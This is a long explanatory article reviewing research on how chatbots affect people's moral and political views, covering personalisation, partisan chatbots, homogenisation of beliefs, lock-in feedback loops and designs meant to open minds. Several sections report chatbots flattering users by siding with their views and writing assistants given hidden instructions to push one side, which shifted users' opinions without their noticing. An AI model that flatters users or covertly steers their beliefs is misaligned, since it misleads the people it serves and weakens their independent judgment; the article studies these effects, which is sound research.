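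People noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference to most of what the researchers measured. All three groups felt closer to their chatbot as the days went by. Those with a personalised chatbot felt no closer to it than the control group did to theirs, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions. On the first day they were less inclined to follow its advice (*d* = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the questionnaire), though this gap narrowed later. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

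Among people whose chatbot remembered them, the rate of revealing personal information grew slightly faster. This gives the chatbot more information to tailor its answers with, and the effect could add up over months. After the five days, both that group and the group without personalisation also felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while the questionnaire group did not. If people stop asking friends, they lose a common source of disagreement, whether or not the chatbot remembers them.

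Akbulut and colleagues didn't measure moral or political views, or how sure people were of them. Five days is also short compared with the years some people will spend with the same chatbot, so it is too early to say that personalisation is harmless.

### Whether people want agreement

A company that made its chatbot less agreeable might lose users to a more flattering competitor. Rathje and colleagues found that people prefer agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, but few companies would sell a chatbot that disagrees on purpose. Naveed and Fain tested a more realistic alternative, a chatbot instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement but stay respectful. They assigned 200 people to discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which differed only in their system prompts. Besides the version that prioritized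 accuracy, two were sycophantic to different degrees and one had no special instructions.

People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one, at 3.76 versus 4.41 for satisfaction and 3.73 versus 4.26 for trust on five-point scales. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already very agreeable. In a separate test, the ordinary version sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. If this holds more widely, companies gain little by adding flattery but may make users less satisfied and less trusting by removing what is already there.

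The ratings don't show that people dislike accuracy itself, because the prompts changed the chatbot's warmth along with its willingness to disagree. A friendlier critic might have been rated higher. The Americans in the study Schaul describes also preferred neutral answers to ones that favoured their own party. But neutrality may feel quite different when a chatbot points out flaws in an opinion someone has just defended than when they are only reading an answer.

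Naveed and Fain also asked people how confident they were in their opinions before and after each discussion. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the overall difference between versions in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests, and confidence also fell more often with the most sycophantic version (9.7%) than with the ordinary one. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the average rise may not all be due to the conversations.

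### Chatbots built for one side

People who want a chatbot that shares their politics can already find one, at least on the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results of political quizzes given to seven chatbots in 2025, including two from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question. It rated Republicans 70 and Democrats 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, while nearly every other chatbot rated the parties equally or declined to rate them.

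But Arya was also erratic. It changed its answer to 42.5% of the questions when asked again, and sometimes scrambled the words of its reply. Digital Trends reported that it often gave left-leaning answers in a later Washington Post test. Truth Search, which runs on the AI search engine Perplexity, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its quiz answers put it on the left. Its owners seem to have changed its sources without changing the underlying model. It is evidently hard to make a chatbot that consistently takes one political side, though a company with enough money and patience could probably do it.

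If people chose among the big chatbots according to their politics, that could affect more people than these small chatbots do. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. If Republicans all used Grok and Democrats all used ChatGPT, each group could get recommendations for its own side even if the chatbots remembered nothing about their users. But the researchers had forbidden the models to hedge and had queried them through a developer interface. In the Princeton audit, where ChatGPT was free to hedge, it almost never recommended anyone.

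People also have many nonpolitical reasons to choose a chatbot, such as its price, how well it writes code, or which one their employer pays for. Facebook users mostly chose friends and pages, and got like-minded politics as a side effect. Someone who picks a chatbot for work also gets its political defaults as a side effect, but there is less reason to expect those defaults to match their own views.

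## Are shared chatbots making a population's moral views more alike?

Most people use one of a handful of chatbots, so millions of users with different views may read much the same answers. AI has made people's writing more alike, and probably some of their arguments too. There is much less evidence that it is making their moral views more alike. In one experiment, people's values became less spread out after they talked with chatbots, but the researchers did not find that people became more similar in what they valued.

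### Wording, arguments and beliefs

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that language models are making people more alike in their language, perspectives and reasoning. Models trained to predict likely text favour common patterns over rare ones, and further training on human preferences reduces variety again. People then use the models' output in their own writing, some of which becomes training data for later models. Sourati and colleagues expect this to pull people towards the norms of wealthy, highly educated English speakers.

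Chatbots could make people's wording, arguments, or beliefs more alike, and each of these changes can happen without the others. Two people might post the same polished paragraph against the death penalty, though one is firmly opposed and the other is barely persuaded. Two others might share a belief but argue for it in completely different ways. Similar wording is therefore poor evidence that people's arguments are alike, and neither similar wording nor similar arguments show that people believe the same things.

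The evidence of growing similarity is strongest for wording. Sourati and colleagues describe research in which language models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. The polishing made the texts more alike in complexity and made it harder to predict an author's politics, personality, gender or age from them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites a growing body of research showing that AI-assisted writing favours particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns.

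Beliefs are harder to study now that some people have chatbots write their answers to open-ended survey questions. Those answers could become more alike while the beliefs behind them stay the same. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that using AI in opinion research can make it unclear whether the research is measuring opinion or creating it.

There is moderate evidence that arguments and ideas are becoming more uniform. In creative experiments that Sourati and colleagues review, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in student essays. After AI editing, the average originality score fell from 2.86 to 2.05 for the most original essays and rose from 1.00 to 1.72 for the least original. Regression to the mean probably explains part of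 this convergence, since the researchers selected essays with extreme scores.

When the AI made only light edits, it improved the prose and kept the student's line of argument, but when told to improve the structure, it added a thesis, counterarguments and rebuttals. Students who hand over more of the work may therefore end up with more similar essays, although some will also see an objection they hadn't considered.

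The evidence that shared chatbots make people's beliefs more alike is weak. Much of the research Sourati and colleagues cite on perspectives is about what models write. For example, researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values and morals 1,000 times, and its answers varied much less than people's did. But we would expect one model to vary less than a thousand people, and the result doesn't show that anyone adopted its answers. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet done long-term studies of people who rely on language models.

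### Do different models give the same answers?

If different chatbots gave very different answers, competition between them could preserve some variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by giving 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times per request. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar the replies were, with 1 as the maximum.

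Different models' replies to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired replies. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are a poor comparison, because any two replies about iPhone cases will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When they looked only at pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is some real repetition, but less than the raw scores suggest.

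Neither team collected answers from people, who might also often use the old cliché "time is a river." In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, a striking 80.5% of replies included the river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt was enough to increase variety. The models evidently have strong defaults but can produce alternatives for users who ask.

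The Swedish audit by Bruinsma and colleagues is more relevant to moral questions than the evidence on metaphors and product descriptions. Most of the models in the audit took similar positions, with Grok the main exception.

### Writing assistants that take a side

The clearest evidence that a shared tool can change beliefs comes from experiments on autocomplete. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions to favour one side.

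People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side in what they wrote. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (*d* = 0.22). The assistant that criticised social media shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction (*d* = 0.19).

Laziness can't fully explain this, because people wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues also doubt that the assistant's arguments gradually won people over, since their posts favored its view from the first sentence. People may partly infer what they think from what they have just written. Few noticed the bias. Even among those whose assistant opposed their view, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

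Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with more than 2,500 people and more contentious subjects, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

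The researchers also told people, either before or after they wrote, that the AI was biased. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying "nothing helped". Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions also shifted people's views more than pre-written arguments did, which again suggests that the act of writing matters.

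Warnings can work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a classification task in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Participants in such a task can check the AI's answer against what they see. But a one-sided case against the death penalty may contain no error to find, so people who have been warned may still accept it.

A half-point shift is large compared with the 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of quiet persuasion. But people in the autocomplete experiments were writing about the issue the AI was biased on, and the researchers had deliberately made it strongly biased.

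These experiments also don't show that people became more alike. If everyone moves half a point towards opposing the death penalty, the average changes but the differences between people stay the same. For views to converge, people who start further from the AI's position have to move further towards it.

### An experiment that measured the spread of values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports one of the few experiments that directly test whether people's values converge. The researchers measured how far each person's values were from their group's average before and after conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and compared these groups with a baseline group.

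The first measurement after the conversations showed no reliable difference in spread. By the next measurement, spread had fallen by 7.6 to 22.4% in the three chatbot groups and risen by 11.5% in the baseline group. The difference from baseline was statistically significant for ChatGPT and Gemini but not quite for Claude.

About half of the typical difference came from the rise in the baseline group, which conversations with a chatbot can't explain. The researchers also conclude that the value profiles became "less varied in magnitude", not more similar. For example, suppose one person values tradition far above freedom and another does the reverse. If both start to hold these preferences less strongly, the distance between them shrinks, but they still disagree about which matters more. Their views would have softened, in the sense of becoming less extreme, but they would not have adopted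 a common set of values.

People's views can also shift in the same direction because they have learned the same things. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue in depth before giving their opinions. The chatbots and the polls shifted people's views in similar directions. Some convergence may therefore resemble the effect of people thinking an issue through together.

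### A simple model of convergence

A small calculation illustrates when shared chatbots would make people's moral views more alike and when they would make them less alike. Its numbers are not estimates.

Let *x* be a person's view of some issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot has a default position *c*, but it follows the user to some degree *s*:

chatbot's answer = *c* + *s*(*x* − *c*)

If *s* is 0, everyone gets the same answer. If *s* is 1, the chatbot agrees with each user exactly, and if *s* is above 1, it takes a more extreme version of the user's own position. After the conversation, the person moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the answer. Putting the two steps together gives:

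new distance from *c* = old distance × (1 − *w*(1 − *s*))

Suppose that *c* is 50, *s* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.05. A person at 80 gets an answer of 65 and moves 5% of the way there, to 79.25. Their distance from the default falls from 30 to 29.25, or by 2.5%. Everyone else's distance falls by the same proportion, so the standard deviation of the population's views also falls by 2.5%. After 20 conversations each, the standard deviation is about 60% of its original value (0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60).

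If *s* is 1.2, the person at 80 gets an answer of 86 and moves away from the default. Each conversation widens the spread by 1%, and 20 conversations widen it by 22%. In this model, how closely a chatbot follows its users determines whether they converge, and the default determines the point they converge on or move away from. Burn-Murdoch's calculation for the Financial Times used the same kind of step, with *w* at 0.2.

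Real values of *w* and *s* probably vary a lot. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people's opinions barely changed during a conversation, while the chatbot's responses shifted clearly towards the user's side. This suggests that *w* is low and *s* is high, so views would converge little. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, one conversation narrowed the gap between opposite leanings by about 21%, which would make *w*(1 − *s*) about 0.21. But the experiment measured low-stakes choices that people made straight after the conversation.

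In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral language model drew the extreme views of like-minded groups back towards the middle. This is consistent with the formula for low values of *s*, though the group members were simulated.

Having twenty conversations may also take a long time. If 5.75% of a person's conversations touch on politics or social issues, the share Anthropic found for Claude in September 2026, that person needs about 350 conversations to have 20 that do. Many of those are practical, though. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations as political, and only 11.6% of those as taking a stance. At that rate, a person would need about 4,400 conversations to have 20 that take a stance. Those 20 would also have to be about the same issue, because the formula describes a single view. Someone who discusses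 abortion once and tariffs once has taken only one step on each.

### What happens if the effect fades

The formula so far assumes that each small change lasts until the next conversation. Suppose instead that a fraction *f* of the total change from the person's original view disappears between conversations, perhaps because friends and newspapers reinforce that original view. The table shows the spread of views after 20 conversations, as a percentage of the original spread, with *w* still at 0.05.

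| Share of the change that fades each time | Same answer for everyone (*s* = 0) | Follows the user halfway (*s* = 0.5) | Goes beyond the user (*s* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 60% | 122% |
| 10% | 70% | 83% | 108% |
| Two-thirds | 98% | 99% | 101% |

If part of each conversation's effect fades before the next one, the spread of views soon settles at a level where each new conversation only replaces what has been lost. If two-thirds of the effect fades each time, as in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, even a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer hardly changes the spread. Two-thirds is a reasonable guess for someone who has one conversation a day, because if 5.75% of conversations are about political or social issues, they would discuss one only about once every 17 days. If changes last as well as those in the conspiracy experiments did, the top row is a better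 guide.

Even if a chatbot's effect on people's moral views fades, those views will stay varied only if people return to ones they formed elsewhere. If their friends and newspapers use the same chatbots, those influences will start to push people towards the same views, and a person's "original" view may drift towards the chatbots' default.

### Models that learn from people who learned from models

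The default can change too, because developers train new models on what people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this creates a feedback loop. Models learn people's beliefs and repeat them, people grow more confident in those beliefs, and the next models learn from these more confident people. They hypothesize that the population eventually settles on a belief that is hard to dislodge even if it is false.

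Their formal model has one chatbot and *N* − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines that with their own evidence. The number λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the stated confidence, and 1 means taking it at face value.

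The trouble is that people treat the chatbot as an independent source when it is partly repeating what they told it. Suppose that the chatbot is slightly more confident than it should be. It passes a fraction λ₂ of that excess to each person, and gets a fraction λ₁ of that back from each of them. One unit of false confidence therefore returns as:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, multiplying the three numbers gives 0.81, so the false confidence shrinks with each pass through the loop. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the false confidence grows almost sevenfold in ten passes. New measurements add real evidence only at a steady rate, so the false confidence outgrows it, and chance errors in the earliest measurements come to dominate everyone's beliefs.

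Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold is exactly 1. Everyone's estimate approaches the truth at or below 1, but the probability of this is zero above 1. In their simulations above the threshold, people converged on a false value with growing confidence.

A model that learns from more people presumably gives each one less weight, so having hundreds of millions of users doesn't necessarily mean that a tiny amount of trust is enough for lock-in. If the model averages its users' beliefs and confidence, λ₁ is 1 ÷ (*N* − 1), and the expression reduces to λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to give the chatbot's stated confidence more than its full weight. The theorem shows that lock-in could happen, but whether it will depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

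### A simulated population and a year of real messages

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had summarised all their opinions.

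Opinions converged on all four topics, and confidence rose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 rather than in the middle. One group was initially divided over whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Its average rose from about 0.5 to near 0.9.

Plain averaging would have left that group near 0.5, so the way the model summarised or adopted opinions must have pushed the group to one side. Real people might not respond like this. The simulated people also had no evidence except the authority's reports, and were instructed how much to trust it.

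To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over time, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The researchers then looked at three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on such a date would suggest that the new version caused it. The trend in variety turned downwards on all three dates. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

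Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain what caused the drops. People may have started using the new version for different tasks. The ideas in someone's messages are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since a user who asks ten questions about abortion may hold the same view throughout.

Experiments with people support one part of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their minds in about 33% of cases where the AI disagreed and 0.3% where it agreed, and working with a biased AI made them more biased. However, judging faces is much simpler than forming a moral view.

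### When less common knowledge drops out of use

People can also become more alike because they stop looking beyond the most common answers. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, argues that language models tend to produce material near the centre of their training data and leave out the edges. In Peterson's model, people choose between traditional ways of learning, which cover the full range, and a cheaper AI-assisted way that covers the centre better than the edges. When the AI-assisted way is discounted by 20%, public beliefs in the model end up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there is no discount.

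*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's description of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" in the information available to people. This can happen even if every answer a chatbot gives is accurate. When asked about eating meat, for instance, a chatbot might always explain the arguments about animal suffering and the climate fairly well, but seldom mention the reasons given by a small religious community. People could keep disagreeing about meat while that community's reasons gradually dropped out of the debate.

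The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have proposed a newer version. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people who work something out for themselves also add to the general knowledge that others draw on. If AI gives them good enough answers, they make less effort and general knowledge shrinks. Below a critical level, learning becomes less worthwhile, so people learn less and general knowledge shrinks further. According to the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can be a net benefit in this model, while very accurate AI does harm because people stop learning.

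*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this result depends on how much AI reduces people's effort, which the economists did not measure. It also calls their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge of its own increasingly hard to accept.

### Other sources and new evidence

One objection to these models is that people also learn from friends, newspapers, churches and their own experience. Another is that developers retrain chatbots on new evidence, so an error may not last.

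The lock-in theorem accounts for part of this, because everyone in it keeps making fresh measurements. Above the dividing line, those measurements still don't correct their beliefs. But the people in the model never talk to each other, and they keep trusting the chatbot however badly its reports match what they see. Real people might trust it less, which could bring the loop back below the line. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and abilities that models develop independently of people work against lock-in, but leave open whether they will prevent it.

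People in Peterson's model also have other sources, but they stop using them because AI is cheaper. The Decoder reports that collapse is avoidable in the model when people see enough value in seeking out diverse information. For now, many real people still seem to use other sources. In the British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, far more people named television than chatbots as a recent source of political information.

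*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn for themselves, copy others or copy an AI that tracked the population's average. Easy copying left the population no better off overall, but this problem disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

This remedy suits practical knowledge better than moral views. A farmer who plants at the wrong time gets a poor harvest and has a reason to look elsewhere, but a person who takes a mistaken moral view from a chatbot may never discover the mistake, especially if the people around them have taken the same view.

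Retraining a chatbot could also correct or reinforce mistakes it shares with its users, depending on the new data. Court records, experiments and first-hand reports add independent evidence, while posts written with the chatbot and ratings from users who already share its outlook mostly repeat its earlier answers. Factual questions have plenty of independent evidence, but much of the new material on moral questions is other people's opinions, so retraining is less likely to correct a shared moral mistake.

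### More alike and more certain at once

People whose views converge may also become more certain of them, even if the shared view is moderate. This follows from combining the model of convergence with the earlier Bayesian account of how people can mistake an echo of their own views for evidence.

Suppose a person gives the chatbot's first answer a weight of 5%. By the usual rule for combining evidence, they are treating that answer as 1/19 as precise as their own view. If they count each of 20 answers as new evidence of the same quality, the precision of their view grows by a factor of 1 + 20/19, or about 2.05. Their uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, falls to about 70% of what it was (1 ÷ √2.05).

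Their distance from the chatbot's default also shrinks, but only to about 70% of the original, not 60%, because people give each new answer less weight as they become more certain. With the default at 50 and *s* at 0.5, someone at 20 moves to 29 and someone at 80 moves to 71. The gap between them falls from 60 points to 42, and both are more certain than before.

Little of that certainty is justified, because every answer mixed the person's own view with the chatbot's default, which never changed. The person had therefore learned at most one new thing, but counted it 20 times.

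Conlon and Schwardmann saw both changes in real people after a single conversation, though some of the added confidence in their experiment was justified.

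## Can chatbots be designed to open minds without steering them?

Some chatbot designs lead people to reconsider their views, but researchers have mostly counted how many people changed their minds, which is a poor measure of openness. The obvious designs also have drawbacks. A chatbot that agrees with its users can entrench their views, and one that argues back pushes them towards whichever side it takes. A chatbot that only presents both sides may make a weak position look as respectable as a strong one.

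*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side of a debate should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the share who agree should be the same on both sides. An answer that satisfies 60% of each side passes this test and is better than one that satisfies only 20% of each, but an answer that satisfies 80% of one side and 40% of the other fails. Stray points out that a machine trained to have no effect on beliefs would lie to stop people changing their minds. Accuracy isn't enough either, because a selection of true facts can mislead.

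The standard of equal approval from both sides suits abortion better than vaccine safety. If many people on one side will approve only of an answer that treats a false claim as plausible, a chatbot may have to give that answer to win equal approval. Designers need some other way to decide which questions are really open.

### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. Models should still approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it.

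OpenAI also wants its models to help people reflect, for example by mentioning overlooked consequences before someone sends an angry email. But a model that decides for itself what the user "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If someone plans to cut off their brother, the chatbot may raise the brother's side of the story, but it shouldn't push for a reconciliation just because it predicts that the user will eventually want one.

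Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One hard case is how to use memory. OpenAI wants models to use memories to understand what people want, but knowing that someone is a Democrat doesn't mean they are asking for Democratic answers. In the Princeton audit just before the midterms, ChatGPT's memory still tilted its answers slightly towards the user's party. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

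Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It should also avoid "false balance" by being plain where the evidence is clear. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that documents like these apply one company's values to users worldwide.

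Both companies published tests of political even-handedness in late 2025. OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from several political angles. Some prompts were emotionally charged, such as "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control" (*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*). An OpenAI model graded the answers for faults such as inflaming the user's view, dismissing it, or covering only one side.

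Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,350 pairs of prompts that made matching requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a Democratic healthcare policy and an essay for a Republican one. A Claude model graded whether the two replies were equally helpful. Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs, but acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its replies.

A chatbot could therefore do well on Anthropic's main measure by writing equally good one-sided cases for users on both sides, which might entrench their views. OpenAI's test is more likely to detect this because it examines whether a single answer inflames the user's view. Neither company measured what readers believed afterwards or how sure they were.

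### Opposing, balanced and reinforcing chatbots

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbot designs. The 83 participants, mostly in their twenties, talked with a chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model. It opposed whatever the person argued, supported it, or gave one argument on each side. Each person then discussed the same question with a human who followed a script and began by disagreeing.

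| Chatbot | Changed their opinion | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | Turns agreeing with the human afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 16 of 27 (59%) | 4.56 | 31% |
| Balanced | 9 of 29 (31%) | 5.49 | 39% |
| Reinforcing | 9 of 27 (33%) | 5.17 | 49% |

The only statistically significant difference in opinion change was between the opposing and balanced chatbots. A third of people changed their opinion even after a chatbot had agreed with them, so some of the change probably came from thinking about an unfamiliar question for a few minutes.

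Song and colleagues interpret the opposing chatbot's result as greater openness. But they counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change, just like a move from "agree" to "disagree", and they didn't ask people how sure they were.

The people whose chatbot had always agreed with them were also the most agreeable towards the human who challenged them. They may have copied the chatbot's manners without being persuaded. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis treated several turns by the same person as independent.

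### Why a changed opinion is the wrong goal

A chatbot design that changes many opinions may simply be good at persuasion. Suppose that 100 people hold a well-supported view and another 100 hold the opposite, badly supported one. If a chatbot that argues against each person's view makes 59 people in each group switch sides, it has changed 118 minds, but the number of people who hold the well-supported view is still 100.

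A better sign of openness would be that people respond to the quality of an argument. Researchers could randomly give people strong or weak arguments against their view, then measure both position and certainty. A well-designed chatbot would make people more responsive to the strong arguments but not to the weak ones. Researchers could also check whether people can state the opposing case in a way its supporters would accept, which people could do well without changing their own view.

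### Equal numbers of articles

Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, tested a simpler kind of balance. Their chatbot, Infobot, offered Americans eight headlines about climate change, four from a mainstream perspective and four from an alternative one. It then summarised the articles they chose, without generating arguments of its own. The main study compared 84 people with strong conspiracy beliefs with 93 who had weak ones.

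Both groups liked the chatbot, and the conspiracy believers liked it more, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. This is encouraging because people can't learn from a source they won't use. But Dubey and colleagues measured trust and willingness to use the chatbot, not changes in belief. Participants also had to read only four articles, so they could choose just the four that matched their own view.

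Infobot also shows how balance can give a weak view undue weight. Two of the four alternative articles described a secret plot by powerful people, and users could infer from the equal numbers of articles that such claims have about as much support as climate science. A designer could reduce this risk by explaining how strong the evidence for each side is, but some users would then probably see the chatbot as biased.

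### Asking questions instead of giving answers

A Socratic chatbot asks people questions about their reasons instead of telling them what to think. Ghosh and colleagues describe a trial with 94 university students in which those who used one got better marks on research projects and scored higher on reflective thinking. In another study they describe, prompts to examine their own thinking led people to explore a topic more broadly and ask more critical questions.

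Those outcomes don't measure moral certainty or intellectual humility. Questions can steer people too. "How do you think your sister felt?" and "Has she treated you like this before?" are both reasonable questions about a quarrel, but the first draws attention to the sister's feelings and the second to her past behavior.

Many people also want a verdict, and a chatbot that replied only with questions would disappoint them. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes an experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about. Those told that their partner was an AI were more likely to treat it as an oracle on subjective personal questions than those told it was human.

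In another design, people state their view before the chatbot gives counterarguments. This helps them notice when the chatbot has changed their mind, but stating a view can also strengthen it.

### A short warning

Designers can prepare the user instead of changing the chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a one-paragraph warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political topic with a chatbot that tried to change their view.

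The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%. Pooling the results in points gave a reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

This result is better than in the autocomplete experiments, where warnings didn't help. People in a conversation can recognise that an argument is meant to persuade them and discount it. That may be harder when the AI's words appear in a sentence they are writing.

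But the chatbots mostly argued against what people already believed, so the warning kept people closer to their original views, whether or not those views were sound. Orchinik and Rand want future research to look for ways to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical. They also note that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot still reduced false beliefs when people knew it was trying to change their minds, so good evidence may still persuade people who have been warned. To find out whether a warning can prevent entrenchment, researchers would need to test one about chatbots that agree with the user.

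### The Habermas machine

Other researchers have used AI to help a group find a position its members can share. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built such a system at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and reasoned discussion can lead people to agreement.

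Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts and repeats the selection.

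In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together, and the researchers found the same main results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

The round of criticism is important for minorities. The voting rule compares drafts in pairs, so if three members of a group of five have the same favourite, that draft wins however much the other two dislike it. The researchers found that successful statements kept to the majority's position but included points from dissenters.

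However, members write to the machine and not to one another, so they can endorse a statement without learning why someone disagreed with them. A vague statement may also win support because each side reads it differently. Researchers could test whether members understand each other better by asking them to explain an opponent's reasons before and after using the machine.

### Several voices at once

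Ghosh and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that chatbots should show disagreement openly. Their design shows answers from several characters side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. Users would have to compare the answers instead of accepting a single polished reply. The proposal is based on a review of earlier research, and the team hasn't tested the interface on users.

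Some research gives reasons for caution about chatbots that present several characters. In one experiment, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. If four characters all lean the same way, a user may count them as four independent sources, although the same model probably wrote all their answers. Models also tend to understate disagreement. When researchers had models simulate 277 professional philosophers, the simulated philosophers agreed on subjects that divide the real ones.

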